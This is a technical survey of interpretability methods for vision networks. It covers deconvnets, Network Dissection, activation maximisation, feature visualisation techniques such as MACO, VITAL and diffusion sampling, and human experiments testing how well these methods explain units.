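The deconvnet takes two inputs, the unit to explain and the switches from the forward pass. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi tested which of these shapes the picture. They kept the switches from one image and replaced the most active unit with a randomly chosen unit or a random mixture of all units. The pictures barely changed, especially for the deepest layer. The original pictures had seemed specific to each unit largely because Zeiler and Fergus had selected images that excited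 it. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe such an image as "already representative of the neuron" before the deconvnet is applied.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found the same problem when they changed the class being explained. They also studied guided backpropagation, a later method that combines the ReLU rules of the gradient and the deconvnet and gives cleaner pictures than either. The table shows what each method passes down through a ReLU when the signal from above is 3 or −3.

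| Activation in the forward pass | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Positive | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Zero | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the pictures each method produced for them. The distance was much smaller for the deconvnet and guided backpropagation than for the gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby (a tall fur hat). The gradient picture changed considerably, but the other two hardly changed. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation also reproduced an image in fine detail from an untrained VGG-16 with random weights.

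Their explanation is easiest to follow for guided backpropagation. With four first-layer filters, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a patch of (1, 0), only the first two filters respond, so only they receive a signal on the backward pass. The ReLU on the backward signal ensures that they are added to the image with positive multipliers. If these are equal, the sum is proportional to (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which reproduces the patch up to scale. A patch of (0, 1) would activate the first and third filters, which sum to (0, 2). With many random filters, the same thing happens on average. Each filter that responds has a positive component in the direction of the patch, and the other components cancel, whichever class the signal came from.

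When Nie and colleagues applied the deconvnet to a small random network without pooling, it produced only noise, because it does not use information about which filters responded. When they added max pooling, a recognisable cat appeared. The pooling switches usually mark places where a filter responded, so they carry information about the image into the reconstruction.

In a trained network, the recovery is only partial because first-layer filters that detect edges drop patches without edges, and each later convolutional layer drops more. The picture then shows which parts of the image got through the convolutional layers, but it shows little about the chosen class.

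The case against the deconvnet is strongest for the top of the network. Nie and colleagues varied only classes, whose signals all mix in the fully connected layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested hidden units, but only in the last pooling layer, and they judged the similarity by eye. They could not obtain Zeiler and Fergus's own network, whose pictures were sharper than theirs. Neither paper swapped units in the second or third layer. These units have fewer layers below them to blur their differences, so their pictures may well be more specific.

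The two papers' results for the gradient also seem to conflict. Mahendran and Vedaldi found it almost as insensitive to the chosen unit as the deconvnet. Both results could be right, because two noisy maps can cover the same object and look alike to a viewer, yet differ a lot pixel by pixel.

Much of the 2013 work does not depend on the disputed pictures. The nine patches and the occlusion results come from the forward pass alone, and the redesigned network was more accurate. The deconvnet is easier to defend as a way to see what a whole layer retains of an image, which is how Yu and colleagues used it. They projected all of a layer's activations back at once and found that AlexNet's last convolutional layer kept more irrelevant background than VGG-16's. For a photograph labelled "mousetrap", the part that remained at the end was the head of a mouse. But the patches are safer evidence of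 what distinguishes one deep unit from another.

### Network Dissection: scoring units against labelled concepts

A person has to look at the patches for every unit, and two people may describe the same patches differently. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the viewer's judgement with a score. They merged five image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts. These range from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, and most are marked pixel by pixel.

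The method runs every Broden image through the network and finds, for each unit, the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. It then enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks the area above the threshold. If M is the marked area and L is the area labelled with some concept, the score is their intersection over union, added up over the relevant images:

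IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

If the unit marks 100 pixels, the concept covers 300 and 40 pixels are in both, the score is 40/360, or 0.11. The unit gets the label of its highest-scoring concept and counts as a detector if the score is above 0.04.

That cutoff is low, since two areas of 1,000 pixels each reach it with only 77 pixels in common. But even a unit that fires only inside a concept covering 5% of all pixels can't score more than about 0.1, because its own area is limited to 0.5%. The scores are better suited to comparing units and networks than to judging a single label. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

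To check the labels, they showed people the 15 strongest patches of each unit in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. A unit counted as interpretable if raters accepted a description that another person had written. The journal version, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, breaks the results down by type of concept:

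| Layer | Interpretable units | Colour | Texture | Object | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 37% |
| 2nd | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 56% |
| 3rd | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 54% |
| 4th | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 59% |
| 5th | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 71% |

The remaining units detected materials, parts and scenes. The shift from colours to objects agrees with what Zeiler and Fergus saw. The automatic labels were worst in the first layer, where printed filters are easiest to read, because the colours and textures in the Broden dataset describe that layer poorly. In the fifth layer, where printed filters are uninformative, 71% of the labels were acceptable, compared with 91% of the human descriptions.

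Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are the right thing to label. They used a rotation to replace the 256 fifth-layer channels with random mixtures of the originals. The next layer could undo the rotation exactly, so no information was lost, but the number of distinct concepts detected fell by 80%. Training evidently aligns many concepts with individual units, at least in this network.

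A label of this kind is only a correlation. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) went further by switching off units in a VGG-16 trained on scenes. For the class "ski resort", the four most important units in the last convolutional layer detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. When these four were set to zero, the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell by less than one percentage point.

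The labels depend heavily on the images used to find them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 units of one network twice, using two different parts of Broden, and 60 of them received very different labels. One was labelled a pool-table detector using the first part and a horse detector using the second. A unit also scores badly if it detects something that Broden has no word for. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) shows that changing the activation threshold also changes the explanation, and that networks use the weaker activations that the 0.5% rule ignores.

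### From fixed labels to generated descriptions

Later methods mostly still used the strongest activations but changed the source of the words describing each unit. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) searched for logical combinations of concepts instead of single ones. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so researchers could supply any list of words without labelling pixels, though the method doesn't account for where in the image a unit fires. Other methods trained networks to write the descriptions, according to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024).

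According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common way to check these descriptions is still to ask people whether they fit the strongest examples. This measures only recall, the share of those examples that contain the concept. If a unit responds only to dogs, the description "animal" gets a perfect score even though the unit ignores cats and horses. The percentages in the table above have the same weakness.

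In 2026, researchers often apply these techniques to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent a layer's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. Showing the image patches that most strongly activate a feature is still a standard way to present it, as in *NeuronEye* (2026). A language model that can process images often writes the feature's description.

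Background features are still easy to misread from their strongest images, as the unit that responded to grass was. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions based on each feature's five strongest images with descriptions from a method that needs no example images. That method adds the feature to the model's activations for a blank white image and prompts the model to describe what is there. Among the 300 features for which the two methods' scores differed most, 125 background features were described as animals when the strongest images were shown with heatmaps of the activation. Hiding everything outside the active patches reduced that number to about 20. The blank-image method avoided this mistake but did worse on most other measures, and a combination of the two methods did best overall.

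Researchers have no agreed way to tell which features, or which descriptions of them, are good. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had one language model describe a feature from the images that activated it most strongly, and another use the description to predict the feature's activations on other images. The accuracy of these predictions did not correlate with the standard measures of interpretability, and those measures did not correlate with each other.

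## Images optimised to excite a unit

The patches that most strongly activate a unit come from photographs in a dataset, which mix what excites the unit with whatever usually appears beside it. A researcher can instead compute an image by starting from noise and changing the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced this method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* and called it activation maximisation. The resulting image is known as a feature visualisation.

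### Following the gradient

Let a(x) be the unit's activation for an image x of length |x|. Keeping the network's weights fixed, Erhan and colleagues looked for

x* = arg max a(x), subject to |x| = ρ

which is the image with the highest activation among all images of length ρ. Without the limit, the search could often raise the activation just by adding contrast. The procedure is short:

1. Fill the image with random pixel values between 0 and 1.
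2. Run the network and compute the gradient of the unit's activation.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
4. Rescale the image to the average length of the training images, and repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly rises any more.

Training uses the same backward calculation but changes the weights, not the images. Erhan and colleagues used "activation" to mean the weighted sum plus the bias, before any non-linear step. In a ReLU network, maximising the value after the ReLU would fail if the starting noise left the unit at zero, because the gradient would also be zero and the search could not start.

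For a first-layer unit, the gradient of w·x is w for every image. Each step adds more of the filter and the rescaling shrinks the original noise, so the final image is "proportional to the filter itself", as Erhan and colleagues put it. Later versions mostly replace the fixed length with a penalty and maximise a(x) − λ|x|², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best image for a first-layer unit is then w/(2λ), again a copy of the filter. For the 3×3 filter with rows of (−1, 0, 1) and λ = 1, the best image has rows of (−0.5, 0, 0.5). Its response is 3 and its penalty is 1.5, leaving 1.5. Doubling its contrast would raise both the response and the penalty to 6, leaving 0.

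Activation maximisation therefore reproduces the first-layer prints, and it still works in layers where the weights no longer apply to pixels. For the second-layer unit that adds up two opposite edge detectors, multiplying the weights through gave a uniformly grey picture, but activation maximisation gives an edge. If the starting noise is slightly brighter on the right, the gradient points towards an edge that is bright on the right, and otherwise towards one that is bright on the left. Each picture correctly shows only one of the two edges the unit detects.

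Erhan and colleagues tried the method on small, fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12×12 patches of photographs. Some third-layer units responded most strongly to digit-like shapes and others to corners. Nine random starts mostly led to the same pattern, which surprised the researchers, but this no longer held when they enlarged the patches to 20×20. One network's first-layer filters looked so unlike the usual edge detectors that the researchers might have dismissed it from images of those filters alone, but its second layer contained Gabor-like features.

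### One position, a whole channel or a class

A convolutional unit has an activation at every position, so the researcher has to choose what to maximise. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the main options. Maximising the activation at one position changes only the pixels in its receptive field. Maximising the sum over a whole channel changes the image to increase the activation at every position, so the preferred pattern tends to repeat across the image. Olah and colleagues used whole channels for most of their images.

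The same procedure can also show what a network associates with a class, such as "goose". *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* maximised the class score, the number that the last layer gives each class before a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Maximising the probability instead can lower the scores of other classes rather than raise the score of the chosen one. If two classes have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88%. Lowering the second score to −3 raises that probability to over 99%, although the image contains no more evidence for the first class. The paper's images were less distinct when it maximised the probability. Olah and colleagues also got better pictures from scores, but they mention another possible reason, that optimising through the softmax may be harder.

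### Why the image fills with noise

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, describes the simplest form of the problem as a search for the image that most activates a unit, with no penalty or limit. On a large network trained on photographs, this search produces fine texture that strongly activates the unit but means almost nothing to a person.

Part of the cause is the number of pixels. A 227 × 227 colour image contains 154,587 values. If a barely visible change to each value adds 0.001 to a class score, the changes together add about 155. Adversarial examples, such as the panda that VGG-16 classified as a busby, rely on the same effect.

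Olah and colleagues point to strides and pooling to explain why the texture in these images is so fine, although they say they do not fully understand the problem. Suppose a filter three pixels wide, with all its weights equal to 1, moves two pixels at a time along a row. Every second pixel falls under two neighbouring positions of the filter, and the pixels in between fall under only one. The gradient of the summed output therefore alternates between 2 and 1, and following it adds stripes to the image whatever the unit detects. In two dimensions, the stripes become a checkerboard.

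In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) offer another hypothesis, which they call tentative, based on the uneven scale of channels. In the first layer of AlexNet-like networks, the five edge filters with the broadest bars had an average activation of 90, and the five with the finest bars had an average of 5.4. For both kinds to matter equally to a second-layer unit, the weights on the fine filters would have to be about 17 times as large. The backward pass multiplies by those weights, so it would push the image towards fine detail much more strongly than towards coarse shapes. The strides and the uneven scales affect different steps of the backward pass, so their effects could well add up.

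### Penalties, blurring and random shifts

The usual remedy is to give the search some information about what images look like, called a prior, or a regulariser when it takes the form of a penalty or correction. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* used the penalty λ|x|² and started from a plain image equal to the average of the training set. The results show recognisable but ghostly parts of objects, with several aspects of a class jumbled together. The penalty is a very weak prior because it penalises fine stripes and a smooth change in brightness equally if they have the same total contrast.

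Yosinski and colleagues corrected the image after every step instead:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

Here η is the step size, ∂a/∂x is the gradient, and r is an operation that makes the image slightly more natural. The researchers tested four operations. One shrinks all pixel values a little, and another blurs the image. A third sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero, and the fourth does the same to the pixels that contribute least to the activation. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and picked four by eye. For general use, they preferred the combination that shrinks pixel values slightly at every step, blurs the image at every fourth step, and sets no pixels to zero.

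Optimising images to excite units in a network almost identical to AlexNet produced edges and corners in the early layers, and eyes, wheels, faces and bottles in later ones. Some of these images contained information missing from the patches that excited the unit most. One fifth-layer unit's top nine photographs all showed dogs' faces, but the unit also responded to flowers on a blanket in front of a webcam, and its optimised images contained traces of flowers.

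These images also bear on a dispute about what classifiers learn. A network could recognise jaguars by their spots alone and contain no information about their four legs. No optimised image could then show a whole jaguar. But Yosinski and colleagues' images of beetles have a coherent structure more than 100 pixels across. Blurring and shrinking contain no information about beetles, so the structure has to come from the network. This argument depends on a weak prior, because a prior that already contained information about beetles could have supplied the structure itself.

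Blurring removes real edges along with the noise. Olah and colleagues avoided this by using a Fourier parametrisation, which describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and optimising the strength of each wave instead of the pixels. They scaled the waves to match photographs, in which broad waves are much stronger than fine ones. Suppose the scale is 10 for a broad wave and 1 for a fine one, and that strengthening either wave would help the unit equally. With plain gradient ascent, the broad wave then grows 100 times as fast, because the scale is applied twice, once in the gradient and once when the result is turned back into an image. Fine detail can still form if the gradient consistently points towards it. Olah and colleagues separated the colours in a similar way, since red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs.

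Before each of 2,560 steps, they also randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Stripes one pixel wide turn into their own negative when they move by one pixel, so any excitation they add at one position tends to be lost at the next. A broad curve hardly changes when it moves that far, so it keeps its effect on the unit.

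### From edges to objects in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues used these techniques to make pictures of every channel in InceptionV1. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a summary of the work, describes a progression from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. Pictures of whole objects follow in the later layers. Receptive field size explains some of this progression, since an early unit covers too small a patch to show a dog. The rest of the progression agrees with what Zeiler and Fergus saw in image patches and with the labels from Network Dissection, neither of which depends on optimised images.

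The order is a tendency that individual units may not follow, and a single picture can make a unit seem further along it than it is. In a middle layer called mixed4a, the picture for unit 143 seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images at once and added a diversity term, which favours images that differ from one another. The term compares two images by measuring how similar they are in which channels are active together. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had edges curving the other way, but all of them showed fur. The photographs that excited the unit most supported the reading that it responds to fur, since they included one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

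A diversity term in the optimisation pushes the images produced for a unit to differ from one another. In a later layer, this showed that one unit responds to several kinds of ball. Another unit's images showed cats, foxes and cars, which suggests that single units are not always the right things to visualise. The term can also mislead, because it sometimes adds unrelated details, such as eyes, to make the images differ. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) developed a similar method, which searches for a batch of images that all excite a unit strongly but look as different as possible.

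### Learned image generators

A neural network trained to produce realistic images contains information about what a face looks like, which blurs and random shifts do not. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues used such a network, called a generator, as the prior. Vitalab's *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator* (2018) outlines how they trained it. One fixed network turns a photograph into a list of features, and the generator learns to rebuild the photograph from the list. The training compares the rebuilt image with the original pixel by pixel, and also compares their features in another fixed network. A discriminator, trained alongside the generator, pushes it towards realistic results.

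Activation maximisation then changes the generator's input instead of the pixels. The gradient runs back from the unit, through the image, to that input, so the search is limited to images that the generator can produce. The results look almost like photographs. Olah and colleagues call learned priors the most photorealistic option, but warn that it may be unclear which parts of a picture come from the prior. If a unit detects only a pair of dark spots above a third, a generator trained on photographs may well add the rest of a face.

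Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, avoided learned priors for this reason. They studied a model that predicts the activity of human brain regions from video, and used the Fourier method to find still images that should excite each region. For a region known to respond to faces, every run produced eyes, noses or the outline of a jaw, which could only have come from the model. The published grid is slightly flattering, because they replaced one of its five face pictures with the clearest face they had obtained. For a region known to respond to scenes and buildings, they got only parallel lines. A generator might have turned the lines into a street, which would have been easier to read, but nobody could have said whether the street came from the model.

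Their optimised face image also departs far from ordinary input. The model predicts that it excites the face region about four times as much as a photograph of a face does.

### Deeper networks: MACO and VITAL

The 2017 recipe works poorly on later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another without convolution. The optimised images had much more fine detail than photographs, unlike those from VGG, and adding more random transformations did not help. The researchers suspect that favouring broad waves is no longer enough in very deep models.

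Their own method, MACO, removes the choice. An image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). MACO sets all the magnitudes to their averages over ImageNet and optimises only the phases, so the image always has a natural balance of coarse and fine detail. This restriction seems modest, because people recognise objects mainly by phase. The average magnitudes don't encode the shape of a shark, for example, so if that shape appears in a MACO image, it comes from the network.

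Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the total contrast, and some of that contrast probably ends up in places that do not matter to the unit. MACO therefore averages the gradients over the whole optimisation and makes the regions with weak gradients transparent.

Fel and colleagues removed parts of the method one after another and measured the effect on the vision transformer FlexiViT. FID here measures the distance between the set of optimised images and a set of photographs of the same classes, so a lower value means more natural images.

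| Version | Class score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 5.12 | 211.0 |
| without transparency | 5.05 | 208.1 |
| also without random cropping | 8.18 | 299.2 |
| also without added noise | 11.7 | 324.5 |
| 2017 method | 3.22 | 259.0 |
| 2017 method without transformations | 12.4 | 312.5 |

Within each method, the steps that make pictures more natural reduce the activation by more than half. MACO beats the full 2017 method on both naturalness and activation, so the trade-off is not strict between methods.

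When Fel and colleagues made pictures from a ResNet, six other networks assigned 82% to 97% of MACO's pictures to the intended class, compared with 20% to 64% for the 2017 method. This shows that MACO's pictures contain features that many networks use. But pictures that other networks fail to recognise may be better for finding the peculiarities of one network. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that a picture might have to depart from the natural balance of detail to reveal a spurious feature, and that it would then score lower on their measures.

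*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the new image to reference images instead of maximising an activation. The references are photographs of the class being visualised or, for a hidden unit, the image patches that activate it most strongly. The method changes the new image until the channels in several layers have about the same distribution of activations as they do for the references.

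For example, suppose a channel has activations of 5, 0, 6 and 1 at four positions of the new image, and the references typically give one value of 5, one of 1 and two of 0. VITAL matches the values by rank, so the targets for the four positions are 1, 0, 5 and 0. The largest activation only has to fall from 6 to 5, but the second largest has to fall from 5 to 1. Plain activation maximisation would have pushed both higher, which is how the same eye or wheel comes to fill a whole picture. Because the matching ignores where each activation occurs, it does little to put the parts of an object in the right places. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL, like the methods they compared it with, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

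A hidden unit's strongest patches can again include things that merely appear alongside what the unit detects, such as grass around an animal. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to the chosen unit. In one example, the reference images for a unit that detects ears also strongly activated a background channel, and the weighting removed most of that channel's influence. How well this works depends on how accurate the relevance estimate is. A VITAL picture is built from the unit's strongest patches, so it cannot serve as an independent check on them. Generating a picture takes about 40 seconds for a class and two to three minutes for a hidden unit.

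### Diffusion models

A diffusion model, trained on a large collection of images, generates an image by starting with noise and removing a little of it at a time. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) optimises the text given to Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates images from text. A language model called BERT fills the blanks in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from the result, and the classifier measures how strongly the image activates the chosen class or unit. The gradient passes back through all three networks to a few vectors that influence BERT's choice of words. A person can then read the words as well as look at the images. The process takes about ten minutes per class.

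Carnemolla and colleagues compared these prompts with simpler ones on 30 ImageNet classes, counting how many of 100 generated images activated the intended class. For 15 classes whose labelled features belong to the object, DEXTER's prompts averaged 88 images and the bare class name averaged 86, so Stable Diffusion's default depiction of the object was evidently almost enough. The optimisation made more difference for the 15 classes whose labelled features tend to accompany the object, where DEXTER averaged 63 and the class name 43. In these cases, the words contain information about the classifier, but the details of each picture still come from Stable Diffusion.

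Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that optimising text limits the search to images that a prompt can describe, whereas a feature inside a network may be a fine visual detail for which no word exists. They propose to leave out the text and draw samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β·s(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of an image among natural images, s(x) is the activation of the feature, and β sets how strongly the activation counts. The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side must be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that 1% of natural images give a feature an activation of 5 and the rest give 0. With β = 0, the samples are natural images, so 1% of them activate the feature. With β = 1, the share rises to 60%, and with β = 2 to 99.6%. Of all the distributions with the same average activation, this one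 has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another) from the distribution of natural images.

The older methods maximise s(x) − λR(x), where R is a penalty. Under the formula, this is the same as finding the most probable image when the prior is proportional to exp(−λR(x)). Choosing a penalty therefore means assuming something about what images look like, and choosing |x|² means assuming they are random noise around an average grey. Even with a better prior, the most probable image can be untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, although a typical sequence has about 600. Zhou and colleagues consider this one reason why optimised images look so extreme, and they draw several samples instead of searching for the most probable image.

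The samples come from a diffusion model. At every step, the program estimates what the finished image will look like, computes the feature's activation for that estimate, and changes the image slightly to increase it. The researchers tested this on a convolutional version of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, using 100 features found by a variant of a sparse autoencoder. They tuned the competing methods to reach similar activations, so that no method could gain clarity by exciting the feature less. Four people then rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four images shared a meaning. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, a forerunner of DEXTER that optimises a prompt without turning it into readable words. Two AI models also rated the new method highest.

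A clear common theme can still be the wrong one. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues also steered the images towards a fixed text prompt, with increasing strength. The content of the images changed greatly, although the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They use this result to argue against guidance by text, but a prior made of natural images also influences whatever the activation doesn't determine. They accept that such a prior may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model.

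## Tests of what optimised images tell us

An optimised image can look convincing and still give a viewer the wrong idea of what a unit detects. Researchers have tested this by showing people such images and asking them to predict how the unit will respond to new photographs.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran this test on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), using images made by Olah and colleagues' 2017 method. They averaged a unit's activation over all positions, before the ReLU, so an image could have a negative score. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one of those that excite the unit most and one of those that excite it least. Nine reference images on the right of the screen showed examples of high activation, and nine on the left showed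 examples of low activation. The references were either optimised images or dataset examples. Participants chose the photograph they thought excited the unit more, then learned whether they were correct.

Borowski and colleagues asked ten people familiar with convolutional networks to judge 45 units from nine layers. Participants were right in 82 ± 4% of trials with optimised images and 92 ± 2% with dataset examples (margins are two standard errors), while guessing would give 50%. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. Dataset examples also made them more confident and, when they answered correctly, about 3.7 seconds faster. These results surprised the researchers, who had included the dataset examples only as a simple baseline.

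Accuracy was similar in most of the nine layers and did not fall steadily with depth. Only the lowest and highest layers seemed slightly harder, with either kind of reference. Borowski and colleagues had expected optimised images to work better in lower layers, where units detect simple things such as stripes. For one of these units, the direction of the stripes seemed to matter. The photographs showed this clearly, but the lines in the optimised images ran in seemingly random directions. The researchers suspect that the diversity term partly caused this, along with settings they had not adjusted for each layer.

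A second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of whom had no experience of convolutional networks. It covered 80 units from five layers and also varied the number of references.

| Reference images | Optimised images | Dataset examples |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine high and nine low | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second experiment, nine high and nine low | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second experiment, one high only | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

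Experts did no better than the other participants, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the drop from 82% to 72%. Photographs kept their advantage even for units that Olah and colleagues had picked as easy to interpret, so unlucky choices of units don't explain that advantage either. These units gave only slightly better results than random ones.

One could object that the photographs had an unfair advantage, because the participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats ordinary images. This is reasonable, but the experiment can't show whether optimised images better reveal how a unit responds to unusual input.

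The optimised images also excited the units about ten times as much as the photographs did. The researchers tried stopping the optimisation as soon as an image matched the photographs' activation, but the resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly anything recognisable, so the comparison was no fairer.

### Covering part of a photograph

Defenders of optimised images argue that these images show what causes a unit to activate, whereas photographs also show things that tend to accompany the cause. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so nine photographs of dogs may not reveal whether the eyes or the face activate the unit. Someone who knows the cause should be able to predict how the activation changes when the cause disappears from a photograph.

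Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether optimised images help people predict how a change to a photograph affects a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly excites an InceptionV1 unit and made two copies, each with a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels over a different part. In one copy the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants chose the copy that still excited the unit more. They were split into five groups of 50. Four groups saw nine reference images while choosing, with a different kind for each group, and the fifth saw none.

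Participants chose correctly 67 ± 4% of the time with optimised images, compared with 60 ± 3% without reference images. Accuracy was between 66% and 67% with dataset examples, with a mixture of optimised images and dataset examples, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants.

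Simple rules that ignore the unit do fairly well, which makes even the small gain over no references less impressive. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible is right 63% of the time, and so is always choosing the copy in which the square hides the plainer region. Participants shown the best references scored only about 4 points higher than that.

The test does not refute the argument about causes, though. The square covers about 16% of a 224 × 224 image, so it will often hide an eye together with much of the face. A participant who knows that the eye alone activates the unit then has no advantage over one who thinks the face is needed. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a square of fixed size and shape limits how precisely they can cover the part that matters. Still, their experiment is the most direct test of the claim that optimised images convey causes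 better than photographs do, and it does not support that claim.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

InceptionV1 is a small network by current standards. A larger network might have units that are easier to understand, because it has more units and could give each feature its own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph test on 767 units from nine networks. They left out the first convolutional layers because people can interpret these more directly by looking at the filters. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

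The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Neither larger size nor more training data made units easier to understand. With dataset examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. The two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse than InceptionV1, even though ConvNeXt's deep kernel slices look unusually orderly when printed.

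Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found optimised images less helpful than photographs for every network on which they tried both. They did not make optimised images for the vision transformers, because they found no generally accepted method. The images worked best for InceptionV1 and for a ResNet-50 trained to withstand deliberately misleading images. They may have worked well for InceptionV1 partly because Olah and colleagues had developed the method on that network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but could not revisit all the other choices.

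In a further experiment on two versions of ResNet-50, people judged less extreme photographs, drawn from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of from the very top. In a collection of 1.2 million photographs, 12,000 activate the unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell almost to chance with optimised images. It also fell sharply with dataset examples, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

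The test would be unfair if the milder photographs activated the unit for a different reason than the references did. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations, which could indicate separate reasons, and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly. This is only partly reassuring, because two unrelated features with similar ranges of activation would also produce a single peak. Whatever the cause, people learned much more from either kind of reference about a unit's strongest responses than about its ordinary ones.

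### Right answers by elimination

The two-photograph test has a flaw that affects all these percentages. A participant can sometimes find the right answer using only the references on the left, without knowing what the unit detects. If those references all show corn, and one of the two photographs shows corn, the other photograph must be the one that excites the unit.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured the effect for two of the networks from the 2023 study. They replaced the exciting references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which contain little or no information about what excites it. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

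Since this baseline differs between networks, the raw scores are not comparable. In 2023, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the vision transformer ViT-B/32 80%. Above their baselines, ResNet-50 gained 23 points and ViT-B/32 more than 26, which reverses their order. The control covers only two of the nine networks, but it casts doubt on any ranking based on differences of a few points, including ViT-B/32's low rank.

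Optimised images can still be informative despite this correction. In Borowski and colleagues' simplest condition, people saw one high-response image and no low-response images, so they could not use elimination in this way, but they still chose correctly in 64 ± 5% of trials.

Colin and colleagues also designed two new tests in which there is no wrong photograph to eliminate. In one, participants click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to appear. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. A description counts as good if it matches the image patches that activate the feature most strongly, according to a model that compares text with images. The researchers also measured how closely different people's descriptions agreed.

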